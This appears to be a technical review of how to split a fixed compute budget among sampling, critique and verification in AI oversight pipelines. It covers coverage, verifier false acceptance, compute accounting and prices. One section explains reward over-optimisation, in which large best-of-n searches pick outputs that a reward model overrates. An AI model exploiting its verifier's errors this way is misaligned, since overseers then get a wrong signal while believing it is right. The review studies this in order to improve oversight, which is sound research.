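# Allocating a fixed compute budget across generation, critique and verification in AI oversight

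## What does the budget buy, and what counts as a better supervision signal?

An oversight pipeline is a sequence of model calls, and sometimes human judgments, that produces outputs from an AI model and decides which of them are good. Developers build these pipelines because people cannot read everything a language model writes and may not be able to judge the harder material. The pipeline produces a supervision signal, which can be a selected output, a label of correct or incorrect, a ranking, or a reward for training a model. Every step uses compute, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide how much to use for producing outputs and how much for criticising, revising and checking them.

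As a running example, suppose a model writes solutions to competition math problems and nobody has the answer key. If a problem asks for a number, the developer can at least compare the final answers of several attempts, but a proof has no final answer to compare, so someone or something has to read the argument.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built a pipeline in which a single trained model both writes and grades proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. On the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 separate analyses of each. The pipeline then kept the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses (preferably ones that reported a fault), and had the model write a new proof from every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds,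 or until a proof passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematicians who assessed the best proofs credited the system with five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. A very large budget of this kind can therefore produce strong results, but it is harder to tell which part of the spending was responsible, because the pipeline ran proofs, analyses and revisions at scale together.

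### Four purchases

A candidate is one complete output that the generator, the model under supervision, produces for a task. Sampling more candidates raises coverage, the probability that at least one of them is correct, but the pipeline still has to choose what to return. Best-of-n samples n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer.

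A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a candidate, addressed to a judge or to the model that will revise it. A refinement is a new output that the model writes after seeing its earlier attempt and, usually, a critique. The natural alternative to refinement is blind resampling, which means drawing a new candidate without showing the model its earlier attempt. In the DeepSeek pipeline, the analysis that scores a proof also serves as the critique for the next version.

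The last use of the budget is verification. A verifier is any component that scores, accepts or rejects a candidate, and some verifiers provide much stronger evidence than others. A formal proof checker can certify a statement written in its own language. Unit tests show only that a program behaves correctly on the cases tested. A learned reward model predicts quality, and its errors can grow on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

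The most important difference among learned verifiers here is how they use compute. A discriminative verifier reads the candidate and returns a score in one forward pass (a single run through the network), without writing out any reasoning. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a developer can sample it several times on the same candidate and average the results. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) do this with a model that ends each check with "Yes" or "No". They score each solution by averaging the probability the model assigns to "Yes" across all checks of that solution.

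Working without an answer key can mean more than one thing. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a reference-free verifier narrowly, as one that may use only the question, a frozen model's reasoning, and further calls to that model. This excludes the reference answer, any separately trained judge, and any update to the model's weights. DeepSeek's verifier falls outside this definition because it was trained on proofs that human experts had scored, even though it grades without a reference solution. The experts' time is also a resource spent on supervision, even if it isn't counted in the budget for a single problem.

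### Four measures of quality

The most familiar measure is the accuracy of the selected output: on what share of problems is the one returned solution correct? Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a critical review of evidence on how to divide resources in AI systems, splits this accuracy into two factors. For a single task,

A = coverage × r,

where r is the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate, given that there is one to pick. More candidates raise the first factor. Better checking raises r. Over a mixed set of problems one has to average the products, since the problems with high coverage may also be the ones where selection is easy.

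Label accuracy matters when every candidate needs a verdict, for example when a developer is filtering data. But a single accuracy percentage can mislead. If nine in ten solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, even though it rejects every correct solution. A better report gives both the true acceptance rate, which is how often the verifier accepts correct candidates, and the false acceptance rate, which is how often it accepts wrong ones.

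These two rates also limit the accuracy that sampling can reach. Emadi takes a generator that is right 20% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. The pipeline draws candidates one by one and returns the first that passes. Of all candidates, 18% are correct and accepted and 4% are wrong and accepted, so about 82% of returned answers are correct. If the draws are independent, allowing more of them makes the pipeline more likely to return an answer but does not change the 82%. That figure is the precision ceiling, the highest accuracy that more sampling can reach with a given accept-or-reject verifier.

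A verifier can rank solutions correctly and still mislabel them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the true reward on the order of pairs of outputs. A verifier that gives every correct solution 0.7 and every wrong one 0.6 orders all such pairs properly, so best-of-n picks a correct solution whenever there is one. But with an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the same verifier accepts every wrong solution. A verifier can also order nearly all pairs correctly but give one wrong solution the highest score, and best-of-n will then select that solution.

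The last measure is the performance of a model trained on the signal. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how extra compute at run time can supply training signals through agreement among samples or through verification. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a signal that works well for selecting responses may not work well for training. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can find the right response among four or, in one part, score all valid answers above the invalid ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when the same reward models picked the best of 16 candidates. When the researchers used 17 reward models for training, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model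 than the one in training. All these training runs started from one eight-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a developer choosing a training reward needs to measure the trained model's performance and not rely on a ranking score alone.

It also matters who does the grading. Mathematicians assessed the DeepSeek system's competition proofs, but Shao and colleagues used their own final verifier to measure correctness on a separate set of 91 in-house problems. Their verifier had also supplied the training reward, so a high score on those problems partly reflects how well the generator has learned to write proofs that this kind of verifier rates highly.

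### Marginal value and the cost of a check

Once the measure is fixed, the quantity to compare is marginal value, the gain in that measure per additional unit of compute. Emadi gives another example with invented numbers. Generating each candidate takes one unit of compute, and each is correct with probability 0.2. A weaker selector uses 0.1 units per candidate and finds a correct one 65% of the time when there is one. A stronger selector uses 0.8 units per candidate and does so 95% of the time.

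In this example, generating six candidates and choosing among them with the weak selector uses 6.6 units of compute and returns a correct answer 48% of the time. Adding four candidates takes another 4.4 units and raises accuracy to 58%, or about 2.3 percentage points per unit. Switching to the strong selector instead takes another 4.2 units and raises accuracy to 70%, or more than 5 points per unit. The strong selector is the better use of compute here, even though coverage stays at 74% and would have risen to 89% with the extra candidates. With other numbers, adding candidates would be the better choice. The example also assumes that a selector's success rate stays constant as the number of candidates grows, which may not be true of real selectors.

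To apply this to real systems one needs a common unit. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word. Singhi and colleagues start from the approximation that a model with P parameters performs 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution runs to T tokens, then S solutions take 2PTS operations. Let a check be λ times as long as a solution, and let the verifier check each solution V times. The checks then add 2PT × λSV. Dividing the total by 2PT, the cost of a single solution, leaves

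C = S(1 + λV).

At λ = 2, generating 16 solutions and checking each one 4 times uses 16 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 144 units of compute, the same as generating 144 unchecked solutions. The checks account for 128 of those units. A chart that compares generative verification with majority voting "at 16 solutions" therefore gives verification nine times as much compute. Singhi and colleagues found that majority voting beats generative verification at most practical budgets when the compute used for checks is counted.

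λ = 2 comes from their experiments. They trained the verifier on checks written by a stronger model, which tended to be longer than the solutions, so they allowed up to 2,048 tokens per check and up to 1,024 per solution. The ratio of actual lengths may differ.

The formula makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that the same model writes and checks the solutions. If the verifier is a different size, λ should be multiplied by the ratio of the verifier's parameter count to the generator's. A verifier one tenth as large lowers λ from 2 to 0.2 and the total from 144 to 28.8. Second, the formula omits the compute used for reading. A verifier has to process the whole solution before it writes anything, and reading a token takes roughly as many operations as writing one. Including this raises the original total from 144 to 208, or to 160 if the system stores the processed solution and reuses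 it for all four checks.

Critiques and refinements can be counted the same way. A critique takes about as much compute as a generative check of equal length, and a refinement takes about as much as writing a new solution and reading the old one and its critique. The opening round of the DeepSeek search had 64 proofs with 64 analyses each, so the formula gives 4,160 proof-equivalents if an analysis is as long as a proof.

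### Operations, latency and price

Compute can be measured in elapsed time as well as arithmetic operations. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured both for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and did all the timing on a single graphics processor. The operation count for two generative checks is double the paper's figure for one.

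| Step, for 32 candidates | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the candidates | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Score each once, discriminative verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 s |
| Check each twice, generative verifier | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

The discriminative verifier, a much smaller model, adds 2% to the operations but only about 0.1% to the time, because it reads each solution in one pass, while a model that generates text produces its tokens one after another.

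Parallel work widens the gap between counting operations and measuring time. Montgomery and colleagues needed 273 seconds to sample one candidate and 288 seconds to sample four together, so four times the operations took 6% more time. Successive revisions can't run in parallel because each one needs the version before it. If a revision takes as long as a first attempt, one solution followed by three revisions would take about 1,090 seconds. That is nearly four times as long as sampling four candidates in parallel, though the number of operations might be similar.

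Prices follow yet another pattern, in which writing a token costs more than reading one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50, the same one-to-five ratio. If a solution is 10,000 tokens long, a second candidate of the same length means writing another 10,000 tokens, while a short check might read the solution and write 500. Leaving aside the problem statement, which both have to read, the check involves 10,500 tokens and the candidate 10,000, so the check takes slightly more operations. But at Fable 5.2 prices, the check costs 10 cents and the candidate 40.

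Discounts change the figures further. Rereading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal reading price, so checking the same solution repeatedly costs less per check than checking a new solution each time. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount for batch work that can wait, and OpenAI offers the same. Both companies charge double for their fast modes. If a model offers both batch and fast modes, a team labelling solutions overnight can therefore buy four times as many checks per dollar as a team that needs fast answers.

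### Three ways a comparison can mislead

Even when the measure and the unit for the budget are settled, a published result may not answer a developer's question. Emadi's review, whose literature search closed in September 2026, identifies three mismatches that recur across studies of AI scaling. The review covers a chosen sample of studies and gives no counts, so it shows that the problems recur but not how common they are.

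One is coverage, which is measured before an answer is chosen. Many studies count a problem as solved if any of, say, 100 candidates is correct, but the user receives only one answer. In the selector example above, ten candidates have a coverage of 89%, but the low-compute selector returns a correct answer 58% of the time.

Some experiments also use information that a deployed system lacks. Researchers working with a benchmark have the answer key, and some use it during the experiment to sort problems by difficulty or to choose which answer to return. This would defeat the purpose of the mathematics pipeline, which is to grade without a key. An experiment that uses the key can still be useful for estimating how much perfect selection would gain, provided the researchers label the result as that estimate.

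The last is leaving some of the compute out of the total. Checks are the most obvious omission, but the total should also include the compute used to train the verifier and to search for a good configuration. Emadi gives a test for whether an omission matters. If method A appears to save compute over method B at equal quality, the saving holds as long as A's omitted compute exceeds B's by no more than the apparent saving.

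Emadi applies this analysis to the 2025 edition of a well-known study by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who matched how a model spends its compute to the difficulty of each mathematics problem. They reported needing up to four times less compute than best-of-n for equal accuracy. They scored the answer the method returned, so the first mismatch does not arise. Their headline version used the answer key to sort problems by difficulty, though they also tested one that used a learned verifier instead. Both versions estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question, and they stated that they had not counted this compute. Their search experiments used at most 256 samples per question, so a fourfold reduction would save at most 192. A developer who had to estimate difficulty this way for every new problem would therefore use far more compute than the method saves, unless an estimate that used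 much less compute worked nearly as well.

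## How much does another candidate output buy?

Sampling the generator again is the simplest way to spend more compute, because it needs no new model and no training. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 0.3, four candidates give 76% coverage and 16 give 99.7%.

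### Why coverage rises slowly

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Using the average p of a whole problem set gives a figure that is far too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On average, the model solves a problem on 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. Using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

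Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model solves half the problems on 54% of attempts and never solves the other half, so its average is again 27%. Ten attempts per problem would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of about 50%. Nearly all the extra attempts would go to problems the model has already solved or can never solve.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this growth across five sets of tasks, with up to 10,000 candidates per problem. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a larger model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Coverage often followed a smooth curve, roughly exp(−cN^(−b)), with c and b fitted to the model and the task. The Pythia models, which were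 trained on less code, were an exception and solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

The smooth curve is puzzling at first, because the chance that all N attempts fail on any single problem shrinks exponentially with N, much faster than the unsolved share of the whole problem set. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the curve to the spread of difficulty across problems. If the solve rates p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts would be 1/(N + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Real problem sets tend to have more very hard problems than that. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of solve rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the unsolved share falls like N^(−b), and that the converse holds under mild conditions.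 At b = 0.3, a developer needs ten times as many candidates to halve the unsolved share.

A developer can therefore estimate the value of a large budget from a small trial by fitting the distribution of solve rates and extrapolating. On synthetic data with a known exponent b, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a curve directly to coverage. In Iyengar's test on real data, the direct fit was slightly more accurate. Extrapolating from 32 samples per problem out to 8,192 candidates, it missed by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the fitted distribution. Both errors are small compared with the 35-point gap between 96% and 61%.

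Coverage figures in mathematics also tend to be too high, because researchers usually count an attempt as correct if its final answer matches the key. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares this automatic marking with marking by hand. The automatic score was higher at every number of candidates tried, and the share of apparently correct solutions that failed the manual check was larger on harder benchmarks. Some of the rare successes that appear only after many candidates may therefore reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which would not help a developer who needs sound proofs.

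### From coverage to a correct answer

Even genuine coverage helps little if the pipeline cannot identify the correct candidate. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at each MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a reward model chose the answer, the largest accuracy gain over the same range was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

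For a verifier that accepts or rejects, Iyengar gives an exact formula for how much each candidate is worth. Let τ be the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. A fresh candidate is both correct and accepted with probability

a = τp,

and it is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = τp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the pipeline returns the first candidate that passes. For candidate number i to be the correct answer returned, the verifier must reject the i − 1 candidates before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1), and then accept a correct one, which has probability a. Adding these chances for i from 1 to N gives

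S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Picking at random among the accepted candidates gives the same result, because the order of the draws is unrelated to correctness. The bracketed term is the probability that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which is the precision ceiling from the previous section.

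If p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.27, s = 0.34 and the ceiling is 0.79. The table compares this verifier with one that makes half as many false acceptances.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, f = 0.10 | Success, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

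Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises success from 0.64 to 0.79. Halving the false acceptance rate f adds 0.04 at 4 candidates and 0.09 at 16. One more candidate adds a(1 − s)^N, so with the original verifier the fifth candidate adds 0.05 and the seventeenth adds 0.0004. A developer with 4 candidates should probably generate more, but at 16 only reducing false acceptances matters.

Iyengar proves the rule of thumb behind the table, which is that success is at most N × f lower than it would be with a verifier that made no false acceptances. With f = 0.001 and ten candidates, the loss is at most one percentage point, and the developer can ignore false acceptances. With a thousand candidates, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees anything.

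A pipeline can generate fewer candidates than its limit allows if it draws them one at a time and stops at the first acceptance. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with no limit, such a pipeline needs 1/s draws on average, which is 2.9 in the example. The average is 2.4 with a limit of 4 and about 2.9 with a limit of 16. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 thus uses about a quarter more compute, whereas drawing 16 candidates at once uses four times as much as drawing 4 at once. Drawing one at a time takes longer, however, and saves less compute on hard problems. If the model cannot solve a problem, a pipeline with a limit of 16 and f = 0.1 draws 8 candidates on average and returns a wrong answer 81% of the time.

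Mukherjee and colleagues also show that the ceiling depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, J = τ − f. At J = 0 the verifier is as likely to accept a wrong candidate as a correct one, so the ceiling is p and no amount of sampling improves on a single attempt.

All of this applies to a single problem with fixed p and f. Over a mixed set of problems, a developer has to average the results, and f can vary as much as p does. When Iyengar ran 80,403 generated programs against the example tests that come with competitive programming problems, most problems had no false acceptances and a few had many. Average success can then keep rising slowly over many more candidates because of gains on the well-tested problems. The formula also assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent, which is false when a model keeps producing near-copies of one answer.

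### When a wrong answer costs something

The formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures. This is often unrealistic in software, where a program with a hidden fault can do more harm than a missing program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how this difference in harm changes the best number of attempts. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with its original unit tests as the verifier. They checked which of the accepted programs worked using HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests.

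When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted, even with compute treated as free. When the harm was set high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

A limit of five looks odd given the formula, because on a single problem every accepted answer is equally likely to be correct, whether it comes first or fiftieth. Sampling is therefore worth doing either without limit or not at all. In the example above, 27% of candidates are correct and accepted, and 7% are wrong and accepted. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the expected harm per 100 candidates is 4 × 7 = 28 against a benefit of 27, so the developer should return nothing. If f is halved, the harm falls to 14 and sampling is worthwhile.

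The finite limit comes from the mix of problems. Easy problems pass within a few attempts and drop out, so the remaining attempts go to hard ones, where accepted answers are much less reliable. With the same verifier and p = 0.05, the ceiling falls from 0.79 to 0.32, so about two in three accepted answers are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks in their data were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The share of wrong answers grew faster for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

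They also compared weak and strong generators. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weaker model's precision ceiling, the weaker model cannot match it on any budget. Several of the models they tested could not match GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, for this reason. This qualifies a result from Brown and colleagues, who found that at a fixed number of operations Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage on MATH than the 70-billion-parameter version. Many attempts by a small model can give higher coverage than fewer attempts by a large one, even when the large model's returned answers are more accurate.

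### Better generators and mixed generators

A developer can't measure a verifier once and keep the numbers, because f also depends on the generator. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have a higher f, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two. This is plausibly because a capable model's wrong programs are nearly right. Stroebl and colleagues examined faults by hand and found some programs that failed only on an empty list or on decimal numbers, which the original tests left out.

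This is consistent with the finding that weak models gain less from sampling, because the two studies measure different things. Iyengar's f is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many correct programs the model writes. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 31%, and the tests accept every correct program. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's, so the stronger model still has the higher ceiling. But a developer who upgraded to the strong model and kept using the weak model's f would expect only 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, about a twentieth of the actual share.

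If a verifier gives a score, the developer can largely correct for this by resetting the acceptance threshold, but unit tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9, which is what chance would give.

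A developer can also divide the candidates between two models, in the hope that one will solve problems the other cannot. This helps if the second model does better than the main one on the problems the main model leaves unsolved. If both models fail on the same problems, the developer has replaced candidates from a good model with candidates from a worse one.

In practice, models mostly fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems correlate at 0.80, and both models solve the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent. Iyengar also looked at 175 software agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Every agent failed on the same 26 issues, and 67 issues were resolved by fewer than one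 in twenty agents. The agents used different models and tools, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough to solve the hardest cases.

### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n has no acceptance threshold. When a learned reward model scores the candidates, the accuracy of a large search depends much more on the candidates at the very top of the score range than on the reward model's average accuracy. Iyengar proves that as n grows, best-of-n accuracy approaches the limiting share of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates, if that limit exists. The limit can be above or below the ceiling of an accept-or-reject verifier.

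Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above every correct one because it overrates some feature, such as a confident style or an unusual format. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1% with 10 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. The reward model's average error is tiny and stays the same, but a larger search is more likely to include an answer it overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

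Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for the true preference and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then selected outputs with a small model and scored the winners with the large one. They measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the true reward gained followed

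R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000. Because d grows so slowly, those 60 times as many candidates increase it only from 2.4 to 3.2.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in true reward. If a score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the reward, then half of any improvement in the score is real on average, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. A decline requires errors with a different distribution, or a reward model that goes wrong on unusual outputs. Giving the reward model more training data or more parameters delayed the decline, though Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the effect of data.

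The theory has since caught up. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a chosen better policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

C/N + ε√N.

Here C measures how rarely the generator produces the outputs that the better policy would, and ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on typical outputs. Adding candidates reduces C/N, because good outputs become more likely to appear, but increases ε√N, because outputs that the reward model misjudges also become more likely to appear. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, C/N + ε√N is 0.25 at 25 candidates, 0.15 at 100 and 0.50 at 2,500. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real pipeline may do better, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows with √N.

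They tested the prediction by generating 8,192 candidates per question with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and scoring them with four reward models. They ran both best-of-n and their own method, which limits how strongly selection can favour any one output, so a rare candidate with a very high score is not automatically chosen. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the generator alone. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

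| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, limited selection | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, limited selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Selecting from 8,192 candidates with the weakest reward model gave worse results on GSM8K than using a single candidate, while selecting from the same candidates with the strongest gave a 13% improvement. Limiting selection removed the loss but added little where the reward model was already good. On MATH, the differences between limited and unlimited selection were within the margin of error. The reward model mattered far more than the selection method, and the largest reward model was not the best on MATH.

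Researchers still dispute how much of this is a flaw in best-of-n itself. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to measuring a reward model by its squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes that error but not which candidate wins. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs, so Sriraman and Block measure how often the reward model picks the wrong output. They judge the pipeline by how often its output beats a reference output. By those measures, no method can do better than best-of-n if the developer chooses n well. They agree with Huang and colleagues that best-of-n still exploits the reward model's errors when n is very large, and they propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

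Choosing n well is hard without the true reward, so several groups have looked for selection rules that are less sensitive to n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores, with an adjustable setting that ranges from plain sampling to always taking the top candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) relies less on scores that look unreliable, using a single reward model and no retraining. An older remedy, averaging several reward models, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

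Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, return to what Gao and colleagues left open, the role of the reward model's training data. Let M be the number of comparisons in that data and K the KL divergence, which for large N is about log N − 1. They prove that the achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K).

Even with a perfect reward, output quality grows slowly with the number of candidates N, because the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Squaring the number of candidates, say from 100 to 10,000, multiplies that distance by about 1.4. Once log N exceeds roughly log M, further candidates stop helping unless the developer collects more comparisons.

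Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true preference and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best gain at each M closely fitted the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

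### Checkers that accept no wrong answers

The limits so far all come from wrong candidates that pass or score well. A formal proof checker removes that source of error. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof that software then checks step by step. If f = 0, the precision ceiling is 1 for any problem that the model can solve at all, and the success formula becomes

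S_N = 1 − (1 − τp)^N.

This is the coverage formula with τp in place of p. A checker may still reject correct proofs, for example by running out of time, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that a developer can compensate by drawing more candidates. If the checker rejects half the correct proofs, the pipeline needs about twice as many candidates.

An exact checker's advantage is greatest on hard problems. Suppose p = 0.001 and the verifier accepts every correct proof. With an exact checker, about 2,300 candidates give a 90% chance of success. With a false acceptance rate f of one in a thousand, the ceiling is about 50%, and 2,300 candidates nearly reach it. Raising the ceiling to 90% requires a verifier that accepts at most about one in 9,000 wrong proofs. As problems get harder, p falls and the tolerable f falls with it, so a verifier that is excellent on routine problems can be useless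 on the hardest ones.

The value of each additional candidate also falls more slowly. At p = 0.3 with the imperfect verifier from the table, the seventeenth candidate is worth about a thousandth of the first. At p = 0.001 with an exact checker, the thousandth candidate is worth more than a third of the first.

Brown and colleagues tested this with 130 competition problems translated into Lean, drawing up to 10,000 candidate proofs for each. Coverage kept growing with the number of candidates, and because Lean identified the valid proofs, every gain in coverage meant more solved problems. With enough candidates, both Llama-3 models they used solved more problems than GPT-4o did in one attempt. For a fixed number of operations, the smaller model also solved more than the larger one, and no precision ceiling limits it here. The models' age doesn't weaken the argument, which depends on the checker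 rather than the generator.

Their results on SWE-bench Lite are less certain. They counted an issue as solved when a candidate passed the project's unit tests, so some of the rise from 15.9% to 56% may come from incorrect candidates that passed.

Generation can still take a lot of compute when the checker is exact. The unsolved share falls slowly if many problems have tiny solve rates, and a problem with p = 0 stays unsolved on any budget. Someone must also state the problem in the checker's language. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the problem's author meant. If a translation error makes the statement easier than the original, a large search is more likely to find a proof, and Lean will correctly accept it even though it proves the wrong theorem.

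## How much does checking the same candidate again buy?

Most tasks have no exact checker like Lean, so a developer often has to use a generative verifier. Its written reasoning varies between runs, so it may accept a solution on one run and reject the same solution on the next. Running it several times and averaging the verdicts reduces this randomness without a new model or further training.

### How averaging works

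Singhi and colleagues sample S solutions to a problem, check each one V times, and return the solution with the highest average probability of a "Yes" verdict. Counting the "Yes" verdicts also worked well.

Suppose the verifier accepts a correct solution on 70% of runs and a wrong one on 40%. With one check of each, and a coin flip to break ties, the wrong solution wins 35% of the time. This falls to about 9% with 9 checks of each and less than 1% with 32. But if the wrong solution is persuasive and the verifier accepts it on 80% of runs, it wins 55% of the time with one check of each and 82% with 32. More checks bring each score closer to the verifier's long-run average for that solution, which helps only if the correct solution has the higher average.

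### More checks or more solutions?

Singhi and colleagues compared these checks with using the same compute to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A version of the same model trained as a verifier checked each solution up to 32 times. GPT-4o wrote the checks used as training data with the reference solution in view, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. They plotted accuracy against total compute, C = S(1 + λV), where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the compute for one check relative to one solution. They tested every combination of S and V in powers of two, with majority voting as the case V = 0.

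Across all the combinations of solution and check counts, verification first matched majority voting at 8 times the compute, and it took 128 times the compute to do 3.8% better. With 32 checks per solution, verification matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But at λ = 2 each solution and its checks use 65 units of compute, so this took about 16 times the compute of majority voting.

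The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and harder questions. QwQ-32B is an early reasoning model, trained to think at length before answering, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. "Prompted" means the model received instructions for checking but no special training.

| Model and verifier | Problems | Compute to match majority voting | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
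| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
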